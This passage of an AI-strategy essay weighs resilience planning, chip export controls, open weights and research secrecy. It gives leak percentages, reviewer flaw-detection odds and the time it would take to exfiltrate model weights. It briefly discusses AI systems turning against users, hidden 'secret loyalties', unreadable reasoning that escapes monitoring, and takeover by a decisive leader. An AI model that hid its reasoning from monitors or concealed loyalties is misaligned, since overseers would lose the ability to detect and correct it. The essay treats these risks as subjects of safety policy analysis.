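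Preparing for accidents is similarly useful. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, whatever course AI takes. Their strategy does not try to win the race or slow it. A hospital that can work without its AI for a week is safer whether the failure comes from a faulty update, a foreign attack or a system that has turned against its users.

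Other measures help under one view and do harm under another. Export controls on chips protect the lead of a careful American developer, but they make it harder to keep power widely spread and may persuade China that it has to act before it falls too far behind. Publishing model weights spreads power by giving more people the means to resist a leader, but it also gives a misaligned or malicious system more places to run. Rapid deployment reveals early failures, which is useful if they resemble later ones. Otherwise, it mostly means that the system that gains a decisive advantage inherits more permissions from earlier systems.

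### Should the leading developer keep its research secret?

Secrecy can have opposite effects. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* estimates very roughly how much algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects elsewhere. If developers publish almost everything, about 67 percent leaks. The rest is mostly things that are hard to pass on, such as huge datasets. If researchers work inside a secure site but can go home, about 47 percent leaks. If they can neither leave nor send anything out, about 14 percent leaks.

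Suppose the leader makes 100 discoveries a year, and a rival makes 30 different ones and also receives whatever leaks. If research is open, the rival gains 97 ideas a year, so the leader's lead grows by three ideas, or about 11 days' work at its own pace. If the leader keeps its research secret but lets researchers go home, its lead grows by 23 ideas a year, or nearly three months' work. With the strictest secrecy, it grows by 56, or almost seven months' work. Ordinary corporate secrecy is probably closer to the middle case, or weaker.

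Keeping a system secret for those months makes dangerous flaws harder to find. If any one reviewer has a 1 percent chance of noticing a flaw, 20 reviewers inside the company have an 18 percent chance of finding it between them. If 200 outsiders can look too, the chance rises to 89 percent, provided that the reviewers don't all make the same mistakes. Secrecy also means that only a few people can use the new system or know what it can do, and it makes a secret loyalty much easier to hide. Cotra argues in *Total research transparency would be nice* that openness would make it far simpler both to work out rules for alignment and to enforce them.

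Openness could also weaken the incentive to take risks. Today's models write out much of their reasoning in words, which helps people monitor them. A company might gain an advantage from a design whose reasoning nobody can read. If every competitor could copy the design immediately, the company would have little reason to develop it. But if companies had to publish every result, they might avoid safety tests that would embarrass them.

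If one project will pull ahead anyway, secrecy gives it more time, which is good only if it spends that time on safety. If power would otherwise stay spread out, secrecy could reduce the sharing of ideas that keeps rivals close. Secrecy matters most if a lead can become decisive during a gradual takeoff, because the leader would gain that advantage by keeping its discoveries to itself. Secrecy does little to stop people from gradually losing influence over their institutions, and it makes the loss harder to see.

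A developer can keep some secrets and publish others. Even the AI Futures Project would keep model weights secret while publishing research, and would limit what leaves a research site to about one megabyte a second. At that rate, a thief using the whole connection could copy a one-terabyte model in about 12 days, but one who had to hide the theft in 1 percent of the traffic would need more than three years. Under most views, it helps to protect weights and to tell governments and outside evaluators what unreleased models can do. The views differ mainly over whether to publish methods. Publishing makes sense for someone who fears a dominant leader or bad regulation more than a secret project, but not for someone who trusts the leader and fears its rivals.
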